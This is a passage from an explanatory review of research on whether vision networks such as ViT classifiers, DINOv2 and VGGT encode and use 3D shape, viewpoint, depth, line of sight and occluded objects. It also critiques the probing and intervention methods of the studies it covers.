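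The researchers suggest that labels teach a network to ignore pose. A mug is still labelled a mug when it turns, and ViT's training included mirrored photographs with unchanged labels. But DINOv2 and DINOv3 were also trained on mirrored pictures and rewarded for producing similar outputs for different versions of a photograph, so mirroring can't explain the difference by itself. The amount of data may have mattered more. ViT was trained on far fewer images than DINOv3 (1.7 billion) or CLIP (roughly two billion, with captions). El Banani and colleagues compared DeiT III, which was trained with labels, with iBOT, which was trained on the same photographs without them, and found that labels made little difference to matching. MAE was also trained without labels, but it failed at mental rotation at every layer.

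Mason and colleagues also found evidence that activations change predictably with viewpoint. They turned one cube figure through a full circle and plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. At layer 16 of the huge DINOv2 and DINOv3, the activations formed a smooth ring that followed the angle. Pictures from neighbouring angles look alike, which could produce a ring even if the model doesn't represent three-dimensional space. But the ring was absent at layer 3, so the layers in between must have made the angle more prominent.

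A failure on this test is harder to interpret. Averaging the patch vectors mixes information from different parts of the picture, and handedness depends on how those parts are arranged. ViT may therefore have done poorly on the Free figures because averaging lost information that the separate vectors contained.

### Matching shapes as well as people do

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) compares networks with people on an odd-one-out task. In each trial, two images show the same object from different viewpoints, and a third shows a different object. The images came from MOCHI, a benchmark that Bonnen and a different group of colleagues published in 2024. The objects include familiar things, such as chairs and lamps, and abstract shapes that have no name. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials in total.

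On a scale where guessing gives 0% and a perfect performance 100%, people scored 78.9%. The large DINOv2 scored 28.5% when the researchers picked the image whose features were least similar to those of the other two. In a trial with three images, where guessing is right a third of the time, these scores correspond to about 86% and 52% correct answers. Even the largest DINOv2 reached only about half the human score. CLIP and MAE also fell far short of people, but the 2026 comparison doesn't include a network trained only on category labels.

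A network called VGGT scored 83.0%, which was not significantly different from the human score. VGGT was trained to predict the depth at each pixel and the position of each camera from sets of photographs taken at different places in the same scene. It first computes DINOv2's features for each image, and then 24 more layers combine information from all the images.

The researchers used VGGT's own confidence in its depth estimates to choose the odd one out. During training, the network predicts a confidence c for each pixel along with the depth. If e is the error in the depth and α is a constant, the loss for that pixel is roughly

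c·e − α log c

High confidence increases the loss from an error, but the second term penalises low confidence. For a given error e, the loss is smallest when the confidence c = α/e, so confidence should double when the expected error halves. Photographs of the same object usually help VGGT estimate depth because their points correspond, but photographs of different objects do not. Bonnen and colleagues gave VGGT every pair of images in a trial and chose the image whose pairs produced the lowest confidence. They did not train the network on this task or on any of the test images.

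According to Bonnen and colleagues, earlier models had matched human accuracy only on objects familiar from training, including the models that O'Connell, Bonnen and others described in 2025. VGGT's success on unfamiliar shapes is therefore an important advance, but multiple views alone don't explain it, because three other multi-view networks, DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3, did not reach the human level. VGGT's training also supplied depths and camera positions, which are direct information about space that a classifier never gets.

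The difference between 28.5% and 83.0% also reflects how the answers were obtained. DINOv2 processed each image alone, and its score depended on the raw similarity of the features. VGGT could compare two images directly and had a confidence output. A fairer comparison would give both networks the same kind of trained readout.

People were slower on trials that VGGT solved only in its later layers. Their average response time rose from 3.2 seconds on the trials it solved earliest to 4.2 seconds on those it solved latest. Across groups of trials, the correlation between layer and response time was 0.80, but it fell to 0.16 once the researchers accounted for VGGT's confidence. They acknowledge that some trials may be harder for any system and that the similarity in timing doesn't show that people and VGGT use the same method.

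### Can the camera see the ball?

Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The 3D-PC*, tested a more demanding ability, which is to judge what would be visible from a position other than the viewer's own. Psychologists call this visual perspective taking (VPT). The researchers built realistic 3D scenes from videos of everyday objects and placed a green camera and a red ball in each. They tested 327 networks and 33 people on three tasks:

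- Depth order: which of the two is nearer to the viewer?
- VPT-basic: could the green camera see the red ball, or is something in the way?
- VPT-Strategy: the same problem in scenes designed to defeat shortcuts.

The first two tasks used the same images, and the researchers balanced the answers so that knowing the depth order did not reveal whether the ball was visible. For most networks, they trained a linear probe on the activations just before the output layer, using 7,480 images of 20 scenes, and tested it on 94 images of 10 other scenes. Then they fine-tuned 317 of the networks, continuing to train all of the weights on the task itself.

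| Task | People | Networks with frozen features | Networks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth order | 74.7% | 15 within the human range, three above it | 97% of them above the human average |
| VPT-basic | 86.8% | Best network 53.8% | Four at the human level |
| VPT-Strategy | 87% | Not reported | Best network 66% |

The depth-order results agree with the earlier evidence that depth is readable from single images. Networks that were better at classifying ImageNet photographs also tended to be better at depth order, with a correlation of 0.66. But on VPT-basic, the best frozen network, a transformer called BEiT, barely beat guessing. The vision-language models of the time did no better, with GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3 scoring between 50% and 52%.

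The contrast between the two tasks is partly due to what a linear probe can compute. To judge depth order, a probe only has to subtract one depth from another and check whether the result is positive. Visibility is more complicated. Imagine the scene from above, with the green camera, an obstacle and the ball in three equally spaced rows. If their sideways positions are c, o and b, the line of sight crosses the obstacle's row at (c + b)/2. An obstacle of width w then blocks the view when

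|o − (c + b)/2| < w/2

To block the view, the obstacle must be neither too far left nor too far right. A linear probe applies a single threshold to a weighted sum, so it can enforce one of these limits but not both. Suppose the obstacle blocks half of the views and the rest divide evenly between obstacles too far left and too far right. Even given the exact values of all three positions, a linear probe could then be right at most 75% of the time.

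The networks' 54% is still well below 75%, so the probe's limits may not fully explain the low score. However, real scenes are harder for a weighted sum than this simple layout, because the depths and the shapes of the obstacles also vary. The probe also used only the activations just before the output, while other studies of classifiers got their best results for depth and matching from earlier layers. The result is good evidence that line of sight can't be read directly from these activations, but much weaker evidence that the networks lack the information about positions needed to work it out.

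Fine-tuned networks are not limited to a weighted sum of their original features, and four of them reached the human level on VPT-basic. VPT-Strategy tested whether they had learned to estimate the line of sight. The viewer's position stayed fixed while the green camera and the red ball moved past an object in small steps, so that the view between them went from clear to blocked and back. Three people averaged 87% on this version, while the best fine-tuned network, a Swin Transformer, scored 66%.

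Linsley and colleagues reasonably describe this as a return to chance. The test had 100 images, so if all 317 fine-tuned networks took it and guessed independently, the best would typically get about 65 right, close to the reported 66%. Maps of the pixels that most affected the networks' answers showed that the networks had located the camera and the ball. The researchers infer that the networks relied on these objects' size and position in the picture, a rule that worked in VPT-basic but failed when the objects moved in small steps.

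### Do these failures show that classifiers have no concept of space?

These results, like a failed probe, are weak evidence that classifiers have no concept of space, though someone who agreed with McDougall could cite them. VGGT illustrates why the evidence is weak. Bonnen and colleagues describe its first stage as a frozen copy of the large DINOv2, the same network that scored 28.5%. VGGT's later layers receive information about an image only through DINOv2's features, so those features must contain enough information to match human performance.

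This doesn't establish that DINOv2 relates one view to another. The photographs also contain enough information to relate the views, and the 24 layers trained on depths and camera positions are a very large probe that may compute the relation itself. DINOv2's low score therefore reflects how its features encode the information, not a lack of information.

Segre, Hirschorn and Avidan (2025), in *Multi-View Foundation Models*, tried to change that form while keeping most of what a network had already learned. They inserted layers that let patches from different photographs exchange information, and slightly adjusted the original weights. They trained the network on matched points in 230 indoor scenes, rewarding it when a point's features in one photograph identified the right place in another, and penalising it when its features moved too far from the original ones. One version also received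 each camera's position and direction.

On 50 other scenes from the same collection, the small DINOv2's average matching error fell from 0.103 to 0.025 in normalised units. The error stayed low even when the viewpoints were very different, while the original network's error rose steadily with the angle between views. On a more varied set of scenes, including outdoor ones and single objects, the error fell less, from 0.140 to 0.078. Accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs, measured by comparing their features with those of labelled examples, dropped from 62.5% to 58.0%.

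Segre and colleagues got most of the improvement by adjusting only the original weights, with the network still processing each image alone. This reduced the error to 0.035. The new features had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the old ones, so a small change was enough to make the features of the same point much more similar across viewpoints, at least in indoor scenes like those used for training. Because the weights changed, this doesn't establish that the information was already in DINOv2. El Banani and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by freezing the weights.

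Segre and colleagues also trained a readout on frozen features to estimate the direction of each surface in a frame of reference shared by all the photographs. The estimate was within 11.25 degrees for 15.6% of pixels with DINOv2's features and for 25.1% with the adapted network's. But the full version of the adapted network receives the camera directions as input, and DINOv2 does not. Converting a surface's direction from one camera's frame to another's requires information about how the cameras are turned relative to each other. DINOv2's low score may therefore reflect a failure to infer the camera's movement as much as a failure to represent the surfaces.

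Segre and colleagues adapted DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SAM, none of which is a classifier. A classifier may respond differently to the same training, but DeiT III's results in the correspondence test give no reason to expect it to start far behind those models. On the widest turns of single objects, the base DeiT III matched points more accurately than either CLIP or SAM. On the widest turns in rooms, SAM was slightly more accurate, at 9.4% to DeiT III's 7.2%. The adaptation reduced the matching error of both CLIP and SAM by at least 80% in the indoor scenes.

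## Does the classifier use 3D information to choose its label?

A classifier's activations may contain depth information that a probe can read but the later layers don't use. The probe can't show whether those layers use it, so the experimenter has to change the information inside the network and see what happens to the output.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found that the language model BERT held information it did not seem to use for its predictions. From the activations just before BERT's output, a linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. After the researchers removed this information, BERT predicted words correctly 94.2% of the time, compared with 94.0% before. Removing information about parts of speech cut the figure to 61.9%. Across the six linguistic properties tested,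 a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much BERT's predictions worsened when the property was removed. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, because removing information at one point only tests whether the model uses it after that point.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found similar mismatches in a vision transformer. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained network to count black squares and rectangles, then copied activations between images with different counts. In the final layers, a linear probe on a patch containing an object could predict the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activations didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe predicted the count poorly, yet the same replacement could change the answer from one to two.

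The extra vector from which the network computes its answer showed a mismatch too. The count could be read from that vector by the middle layers, but replacing the vector had no effect until the final layers, perhaps because later layers were still adding information to it. The layer where depth is easiest to read may therefore be the wrong place to test whether depth affects the label. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) addresses this problem for visual cues in image classifiers by repeating a matched removal at every layer to find the point after which the removal no longer undoes the cue's effect.

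### Removing a direction and swapping a component

The simplest way to remove a property uses the weights w of a linear probe. Dividing w by its length gives the direction ŵ, and the experimenter subtracts from the activations h whatever part of them lies along it:

h' = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

The small probe in the earlier worked example had w = (2, −1) and b = 2, and it estimated a depth of 5.0 m for a patch with h = (2, 1). Here w has length √5, so (h·ŵ)ŵ = (3/5)(2, −1) = (1.2, −0.6), and

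h' = (2, 1) − (1.2, −0.6) = (0.8, 1.6)

The probe's estimate for the edited patch is 2×0.8 − 1.6 + 2 = 2.0 m, which is just b.

The experimenter can also replace the component with the one from another image. If g is the vector for the corresponding patch in that image, the edited vector is

h' = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ + (g·ŵ)ŵ

With g = (0, 0.5), for which the probe estimates 1.5 m, the result is (0.6, 1.7). The probe now estimates 1.5 m for this patch too, and the part of h at right angles to ŵ is unchanged. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, removing information shows whether a network's behaviour depends on it, and swapping it tests whether it is sufficient to produce that behaviour. In both cases, the experimenter must run the rest of the network on the edited activations and record its answer.

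### Removing everything a linear probe can read

Removing one direction can leave the property readable elsewhere. Suppose one activation encodes a patch's depth plus its brightness, d + s, and another encodes the brightness s alone. A probe with w = (1, −1) recovers the depth exactly. Removing its direction gives

h' = (s + d/2, s + d/2)

The original probe now gives the same estimate for every patch. But a new probe can still estimate depth from what remains, almost perfectly if brightness varies little. So a network might still be using depth even if its label stays the same after this edit.

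Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the removal. They trained a probe, removed its directions, trained a new probe on what was left, and continued until the probes did little better than always guessing the most common answer. This can remove too much. In the brightness example, a second round would remove the direction (1, 1) and leave nothing, so the network would lose the brightness too. To remove the grammatical relations between words from BERT, they had to remove 738 of its 768 directions, and accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions instead lowered accuracy to 12.3%, so most of the drop may have had little to do with grammar.

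In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment and found that the random removal did even more damage than the targeted one. They then tried LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property and distorts the activations less. For a single number such as depth, LEACE subtracts along the direction in which the activations vary with that number. If brightness and depth vary independently, that direction is (1, 0) in the example, so subtracting along it leaves (s, s), which contains all of the brightness and no depth. In BERT, LEACE needed to remove only 41 directions to erase the grammatical relations. Accuracy fell to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% when the researchers removed 41 random directions. This is much better evidence that BERT used the relations.

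Even after complete linear erasure, a network's later layers might still recover depth, because they are nonlinear and can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum can't. Depth is also correlated with category, so erasing all linear information about depth would erase some information about category too. Classification could therefore become less accurate even if the network never used depth. An experimenter could reduce this problem by erasing only the differences in depth among objects of the same category.

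### The interventions in *From Edges to Depth*

Sanghavi tried both simple interventions on the classifier whose depth errors were lowest in the middle layers. At each layer, Sanghavi removed the linear probe's direction from every patch and measured the probe's error again. For comparison, Sanghavi removed ten random directions, one at a time.

| Layer | Original error | Probe's direction removed | Random direction removed |
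|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.127 m | 2.850 m (+153%) | 1.228 m (+9%) |
| 5 | 0.875 m | 2.291 m (+162%) | 0.874 m (no increase) |
| 6 | 0.878 m | 1.305 m (+49%) | 0.892 m (+2%) |
| 8 | 0.875 m | 1.601 m (+83%) | 0.874 m (no increase) |
| 12 | 0.992 m | 2.331 m (+135%) | 0.992 m (no increase) |

Removing the probe's direction raised the error by 49% to 165% across all 13 layers. Sanghavi reports that removing random directions changed it by less than 1%, which holds for most layers in the table but not for layers 0 and 6. Sanghavi concludes that the network concentrates depth in a single direction, and even suggests that engineers could compress the other directions with little harm to the network's geometry.

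The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the result follows from the arithmetic of the edit. After the removal, w·h' = 0 for every patch, so the probe outputs its constant b whatever the photograph shows. Any linear probe that had been doing better than a constant would get worse. How much the error increases depends on how far b is from the true depths. If b were 0, for example, the new error would equal the average depth of the test patches. Sanghavi takes the smaller increase at layer 6 as a sign that the network spreads depth over several directions there, but the probe outputs a constant at that layer too, and that constant was a better guess. Testing whether depth was still readable would require training a new probe on the edited activations, which Sanghavi doesn't report doing.

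Sanghavi recognises the danger of circularity and gives two replies. One is that the error rises smoothly as the experimenter removes more of the direction, whereas an arbitrary direction would produce erratic changes. But if the experimenter removes a fraction α of the component, the probe's estimate is

b + (1 − α)(w·h)

Every estimate moves in a straight line from its original value to b, so the average error changes smoothly for any linear probe, whatever it has learned.

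Sanghavi also replies that removing random directions does almost no damage. This would be true even of a probe with meaningless weights, because in a space of 768 dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given w. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, so removing the random direction barely changes the probe's output. Sanghavi claims in the discussion that the random control rules out circularity, but concedes in the limitations that the experiment shows only that the direction w matters to the probe, and that a causal claim about classification would require measuring the classifier's output.

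The swapping experiment is more informative because the network's own layers come between the edit and the measurement. Sanghavi chose 20 pairs of images with very different depths, swapped the depth component at one layer and measured how far the outputs of probes at later layers shifted towards the other image's depth, with 100% being a full shift. After a swap at layer 1, the shift was 12% at layer 2 and 5% at layer 3. After a swap at layer 8, it was 76% at layer 9, 40% at layer 10 and 18% at layer 12.

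Sanghavi infers that the network partly works out depth again at each layer instead of just carrying it forward. That is possible, but the shift could also fade if the network carried the change forward untouched. Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a change that later layers ignored would remain in the vector. However, the later layer's probe has its own weights, and if its direction were at 60 degrees to the earlier probe's, it would register only half of the change (assuming weights of the same length), because cos 60° = 0.5. Separating the two explanations would require the angles between the probes, which Sanghavi doesn't give.

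In both experiments, Sanghavi measures a probe's depth estimate, never whether any photograph's label changed. The swap does show that changing the depth component affects what later layers contain. But the 18% that reaches layer 12 is in patch vectors that a standard ViT no longer uses to compute the label.

### Experiments that measure the label

No published study appears to have erased or altered depth information inside an ordinary image classifier and then checked whether its labels changed. For instance, nobody seems to have tested whether a classifier would label a toy car as a real car if its activations were changed to signal a greater distance. The closest experiments changed properties other than depth.

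Huang, Song and Liu (2022), in *Real-world size of objects serves as an axis of object space*, studied AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They found the directions in which the activations of its fourth convolutional layer varied most across 50,000 photographs. The direction with the second-largest variation tracked the logarithm of an object's usual size, measured on 100 objects from a thumbtack to the Colosseum. An untrained AlexNet had no such direction. Removing the component along this direction before running the later layers reduced the trained network's accuracy from 52.6% to 48.5%. Removing the size direction in other convolutional networks gave similar results.

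This does test whether the classifier uses the information, since the outcome is the label, and an object's real size is relevant to estimating its distance. But the size direction seems to encode how big things with a certain appearance usually are. It responded to silhouettes alone and to textures alone, and its response didn't change when an object was made larger or smaller in the picture. Huang and colleagues say that networks like this are unlikely to tell a toy car from a real one by size.

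The fall in accuracy is also hard to attribute to size alone. Usual size explained only about half of the variation along the direction (R² = 0.48), so removing the direction also removed other information. Huang and colleagues compared the drop with the effect of removals based on an untrained AlexNet. A stricter control would remove directions from the trained network that are unrelated to size but account for as much of the variation in its activations as the size direction does.

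Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021), in *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, tested an object's location, orientation and scale in the picture, which don't define its category. They used a small recurrent network, which processes an image in several steps and feeds activations from later layers back to earlier ones. Each image contained one intact digit or piece of clothing among scrambled fragments of others, and the network classified the intact object correctly 81.2% of the time. Each property had two possible values, so chance accuracy for a probe was 50%. The probes' average accuracy rose from 65% at the first step to 85% at the fourth.

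To test for use, Thorat and colleagues replaced the network's feedback with feedback from an altered copy of the image, in which the object was, say, at the bottom instead of the top. As a control, they put the numbers in the replacement feedback in random order, which made it wrong without pointing consistently to a different location. They measured the importance of a property as

(accuracy with control feedback − accuracy with misleading feedback) / original accuracy

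Misleading feedback about location, orientation or scale did more harm than the control. Location was important in the feedback to the input, where the network used it at later steps to suppress clutter around the object.

The researchers then trained the same kind of network on images without clutter. Probes could read the three properties more accurately than before, but the information was much less useful to the network, since misleading feedback now had very little effect on the labels. All of the objects were flat, so the experiment doesn't directly test the use of 3D information, but it suggests that a classifier might use depth to separate an object from its surroundings. If so, a classifier trained on cluttered photographs might use depth more than one trained on objects against plain backgrounds, even if a probe read depth equally well from both.

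DINOv2, which learned without labels, also provides some indirect evidence. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) broke its activations down into combinations of 32,000 recurring patterns and calculated how much each pattern contributed to linear readouts for different tasks. The readouts for naming objects and estimating depth drew on different patterns, often with little overlap. The patterns important for depth responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine detail. A network could thus contain good depth information that a readout for categories mostly doesn't use. But the researchers trained these readouts on the network's output features, so earlier layers may still have used depth to compute the patterns important for naming objects.

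### Classifiers built around 3D objects

Researchers have designed some classifiers to use 3D structure. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025) describes one called CAVE, which represents each category as a box with feature vectors spread over its surface. Its training photographs must be labelled with the object's pose as well as its category. The pose determines where each point on the box falls in the photograph, and training makes the vector at that point resemble the image features there. A vector on the front of the "car" box therefore comes to represent the fronts of cars, whatever angle they are photographed from. CAVE then groups similar vectors and keeps one average vector per group.

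To label a new photograph, CAVE compares the features at each location with every category's stored vectors and picks the closest match. It scores each category by adding up the similarities of its matches. If three locations match bicycle vectors with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a fourth matches a car vector with 0.6, "bicycle" scores 2.4 and "car" scores 0.6. Covering one wheel removes some of the bicycle's matches but can leave the others in place.

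Pham and colleagues compared CAVE with other classifiers designed or adapted to make their decisions easier to explain. Two of the strongest were a label-free concept bottleneck model (LF-CBM), which bases its label on concepts suggested by a language model, and PIP-Net, which looks for typical image parts. The table shows the percentage of photographs labelled correctly at different levels of occlusion.

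| Classifier | No occlusion | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAVE | 99.4 | 96.9 | 86.6 | 54.7 |
| LF-CBM | 98.4 | 89.5 | 68.7 | 40.9 |
| PIP-Net, with ResNet-50 | 96.1 | 88.3 | 73.9 | 50.1 |

CAVE's advantage was largest at 40–60% occlusion, where it scored almost 13 percentage points higher than PIP-Net. On a separate test with unusual poses, shapes, backgrounds, textures and weather, CAVE scored 81.4%, second to LF-CBM's 83.6%.

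3D structure plays a smaller role in choosing CAVE's label than the boxes suggest. A vector's position on the box matters during training, because it determines which image features that vector learns to resemble, but the score doesn't include it. After training, one could move the bicycle's vectors to random places on its box, and every photograph would get the same label as before. CAVE doesn't check whether the matched parts fit together as a solid bicycle seen from one position. By the standard of the use claim, 3D information shapes what CAVE learns, but CAVE doesn't need to work out the geometry of a new photograph to label it.

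The occlusion results also don't show how much of the advantage comes from 3D structure. CAVE had pose labels in training, and it adds up evidence from separate locations, which could help it recognize partly covered objects even if its boxes were flat. The comparison doesn't include a plain ResNet-50. A better control would keep CAVE's matching method but train it with the pose labels shuffled among the photographs. If most of the advantage disappeared, it probably came from correct 3D alignment.

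CAVE's success is not evidence that ordinary classifiers use 3D information, because an ordinary classifier never receives pose labels and has no boxes. A steeper drop under occlusion would not show that an ordinary classifier lacks 3D information either. It might represent the visible surfaces well and still depend on the covered part to choose the label.

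## Can a network that sees one image at a time represent hidden objects?

A network that sees one image at a time cannot tell whether an object completely out of sight is still there, and showing this doesn't require an experiment. Two films of the same room could end on the same frame, a screen in a room that otherwise looks empty, after different events. In one, a ball rolls behind the screen and stops there. In the other, it rolls behind the screen, comes out on the far side and leaves the picture. A network given only the final frame receives the same input in both cases.

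As with the photograph of the closed box, a classifier computes the same activations for both final frames. A probe that has to say whether a ball is behind the screen must then give the same answer for both films, so it is right about one and wrong about the other. Over any number of such pairs it scores exactly 50%, whichever layer it reads and however powerful it is. (A probe that answers at random scores 50% on average.)

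The argument has two premises: the network carries nothing over from earlier frames, and the ball leaves no visible trace, such as a shadow or a reflection. If a shadow stuck out from behind the screen, a classifier might detect the ball from it, but so could a person who hadn't seen the earlier frames.

The argument doesn't depend on training, so it applies equally to a classifier, to DINOv2 and to a network trained on millions of separate film frames. A network might learn that screens in films often hide balls, but it would treat a hidden ball as equally likely in both films. A network that sees one image at a time therefore cannot have object permanence in the strict sense. Pasting earlier frames next to the last one in a single picture would avoid the problem, but only because the input would then include the history.

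### What to look for when part of an object is visible

A network that sees one image at a time could still perform amodal completion, which means filling in the hidden part of a partly covered object. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) describes how psychologists test for this in people. An experimenter briefly shows a circle with a piece covered, then asks whether two new shapes are identical. People answer faster when the new shapes are full circles than when they match the visible fragment, which suggests that they represented the whole circle.

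An experimenter can probe a network for whether two visible fragments belong to one object, which of two surfaces is in front, and how far an object extends behind whatever covers it. A network can use shortcuts on all three tests. Two pieces of one cat usually have the same fur, the nearer object is often lower in the picture, and the position and size of the visible part are enough for a rough guess at the hidden part.

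### Do two fragments belong together?

Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, tested for the first of these with photographs in which something in front divides an object into separate pieces. For each pair of regions A and B, they averaged a network's features over each region to get two vectors, v_A and v_B. A linear probe then computed

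w·|v_A − v_B| + b

where the bars mean the absolute value of each difference. The probe had to decide whether the regions were pieces of one object, such as the two ends of a sofa behind a person, or came from different objects. The researchers trained it on 19,238 pairs, chose the best layer on other photographs and tested it on 44,266 new pairs. They used similar probes for other properties, including which of two regions was farther away.

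The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), as a percentage. This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive pair higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give an AUC of 50.

| Network | Training signal | Pieces of one object | Which region is farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Generating images from text | 84.8 | 99.6 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 84.4 | 99.7 |
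| OpenCLIP | Captions | 81.2 | 99.2 |
| DINOv1 | Images alone | 79.9 | 97.1 |
| VQGAN | Generating images | 78.4 | 91.8 |

Linear probes could read depth order almost perfectly, but they read the grouping of fragments less well. Zhan and colleagues say that the networks may model occlusion poorly, or that a linear probe may not be enough to read it. They did not test an untrained network or one trained on category labels.

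Even the scores around 84 may overstate how well the features support completion. In the researchers' example, the negative pair is a piece of sofa and a computer monitor. The probe is a weighted measure of how much two regions differ, so it can get such a pair right just because upholstery doesn't look like a screen. DINOv1's best layer for this task was the third of 12, and VQGAN's was the second of 48. Layers that early are more likely to encode colour and texture than whole objects. Negative pairs from two sofas of the same model would make a much harder test.

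Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, did include a classifier. They asked whether two patches of a photograph belong to the same object, using a probe that multiplies activations from one patch, x, by activations from the other, y:

σ(xᵀWy + b)

W is a trained grid of weights, and σ turns the result into a probability. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" was right 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 84.2% accuracy on a large ViT trained on ImageNet's labels, 90.2% on the large DINOv2, 82.9% on CLIP and 76.3% on MAE. Compared with that baseline, the probe made 42% fewer errors with the classifier's features and 64% fewer with DINOv2's.

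This is good evidence that a network trained only to name what is in a picture can learn something about which parts go together. The low score for MAE, which is also a large ViT, suggests that the architecture alone doesn't explain the result, although an untrained ViT would have been a more direct control. A threshold on the distance between two patches' vectors scored 77.2%, so the classifier beat this simple similarity test by less than it beat always answering "different".

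The test is weaker evidence about hidden parts, because it included all kinds of patch pairs, and many patches of the same object lie side by side with nothing between them. Li and colleagues show one photograph of overlapping deer in which the probe links disconnected parts of the same animal, but those features come from DINOv2. They also gave DINOv2 a picture of two identical red cars. In the middle layers the probe could tell the cars' patches apart, but in later layers it increasingly treated the two cars as one object.

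Distance matters for completion because a cover pushes the visible pieces of an object apart. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often a similar probe links two patches of one object that are d patches apart, and found that the probability roughly follows

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where a, λ and c are fitted constants. For DINOv3 on everyday photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. The fitted λ was 5.5, meaning that the part of the signal that depends on distance shrinks to 37% of its size over 5.5 patches.

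Singal argues that distant patches of an object remain linked, because the curve levels off at c ≈ 0.43 instead of falling to zero. Half of the training pairs came from the same object, so guessing alone would link half of all pairs. It is therefore hard to judge whether 0.43 indicates a link without the figure for patches of different objects at the same distance.

Singal also tested occlusion directly. The models at first seemed to group patches of partly covered objects 8 to 10 percentage points better than patches of uncovered ones, but only because the covered objects were larger in the picture. Among objects of similar size, the difference was 0.3 points for DINOv3 and −1.3 for DINOv2. Singal concludes that occlusion doesn't affect the grouping. However, both patches of a pair could lie on the same side of the cover, so the test doesn't isolate the pairs that span it, which are the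 ones that matter for completion.

The same experiments support the worry about the sofa and the monitor. When two patches came from different objects of the same class, the probe was 12 to 13 points less likely to separate them than when the classes differed. With a threshold on raw similarity instead of the probe, the gap was only about 5 or 6 points. Some of the apparent knowledge of individual objects is therefore knowledge of categories. Singal didn't test a classifier, but a network trained on category labels is likely to share this weakness, since two adjacent sheep have the same label.

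### Which surface is in front, and what lies behind it?

An experiment in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* tested VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional classifier. The experiment builds on the finding that, in visual search, people are slow to find a display in which one shape partly covers another among displays that show the same two shapes uncovered, presumably because they see the same two objects in both. People are much faster when the displays differ by the same features in the flat picture but no shape appears to cover another.

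Let d₁ be the distance between the network's activations for the two displays that differ only in occlusion, and d₂ the distance for the displays with the equivalent flat difference. The occlusion index is

(d₂ − d₁)/(d₂ + d₁)

If a network completes the covered shape, d₁ should be small and the index positive. For example, the index is 0.5 if d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 3. In VGG-16 the index was negative at every layer, though it approached zero in the later ones. The result was the same for displays that differed in which shape was in front.

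VGG-16 thus doesn't treat covered and uncovered shapes as alike the way people do. But as with the line drawings of solids, an overall distance could miss information carried by only a few units, so the index can't rule out completion.

One way to test for hidden extent is to train a probe to draw the covered part of an object. *Foreseeing the Invisible* (2026) did this for fossil leaves with missing or covered parts. When the researchers froze a pretrained network and trained only the layers that draw the outline, those layers produced a smooth, roughly elliptical shape in the right place, but without the geometry of a leaf. Accurate completion required training the whole network.

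The researchers think the pretrained features already represent objects well enough to extend one beyond its visible part. But someone who knew only the visible fragment's position and size would also draw an ellipse around it. A useful control would give the same drawing layers only a mask of the visible part. The success after further training doesn't show that the pretrained features were sufficient, because the network may have learned to complete leaves during that training.

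Better results with frozen features wouldn't necessarily show that the network represents hidden objects either. *Learnable Shape Prototypes with Occlusion-Geometry-Guided Injection for Amodal Instance Segmentation* (2026) describes a system that uses a frozen DINOv2 to complete partly covered objects. The system also receives the outline of the visible part and, as the title indicates, learns a stock of typical shapes. If it draws the hidden half of a car correctly, the shape may come from that stock, with DINOv2's features used only to identify the visible half as part of a car.

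### Can recurrence free a network from the visible input?

Peters and Kriegeskorte argue that the problem lies in how recognition networks process images. When a ball rolls behind a box, they write, people keep track of it in an "object file", a short-term record of where the object is and some of its properties. Feedforward convolutional networks, in which activity passes from input to output once, analyse each frame separately, and their representations "remain tethered to the input and lack any concept of an object".

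The first half of that claim is certainly right about hidden objects, by the argument about the two films. The second half goes further, and Li and colleagues present their results as evidence against views of this kind. The disagreement arises partly because Peters and Kriegeskorte were writing about convolutional networks, while Li and colleagues tested transformers. It is also about how much a concept of an object requires. Knowing which visible patches go together is enough to group the parts of a ball, but not to keep track of the ball when it is behind a box.

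Peters and Kriegeskorte argue that recurrent networks can handle partly covered objects more efficiently than feedforward ones. A feedforward network that relied on fixed filters would need them for every shape, size and position, and for every way one object can cover another. A recurrent network could use feedback to combine a smaller set of parts as each image requires. People also take time to fill in the hidden parts of an object, which suggests repeated processing. *Beyond core object recognition* also found, using magnetic recordings of brain activity, behavioural tests and computer models, that recurrent processing plays a major role when people recognise covered objects.

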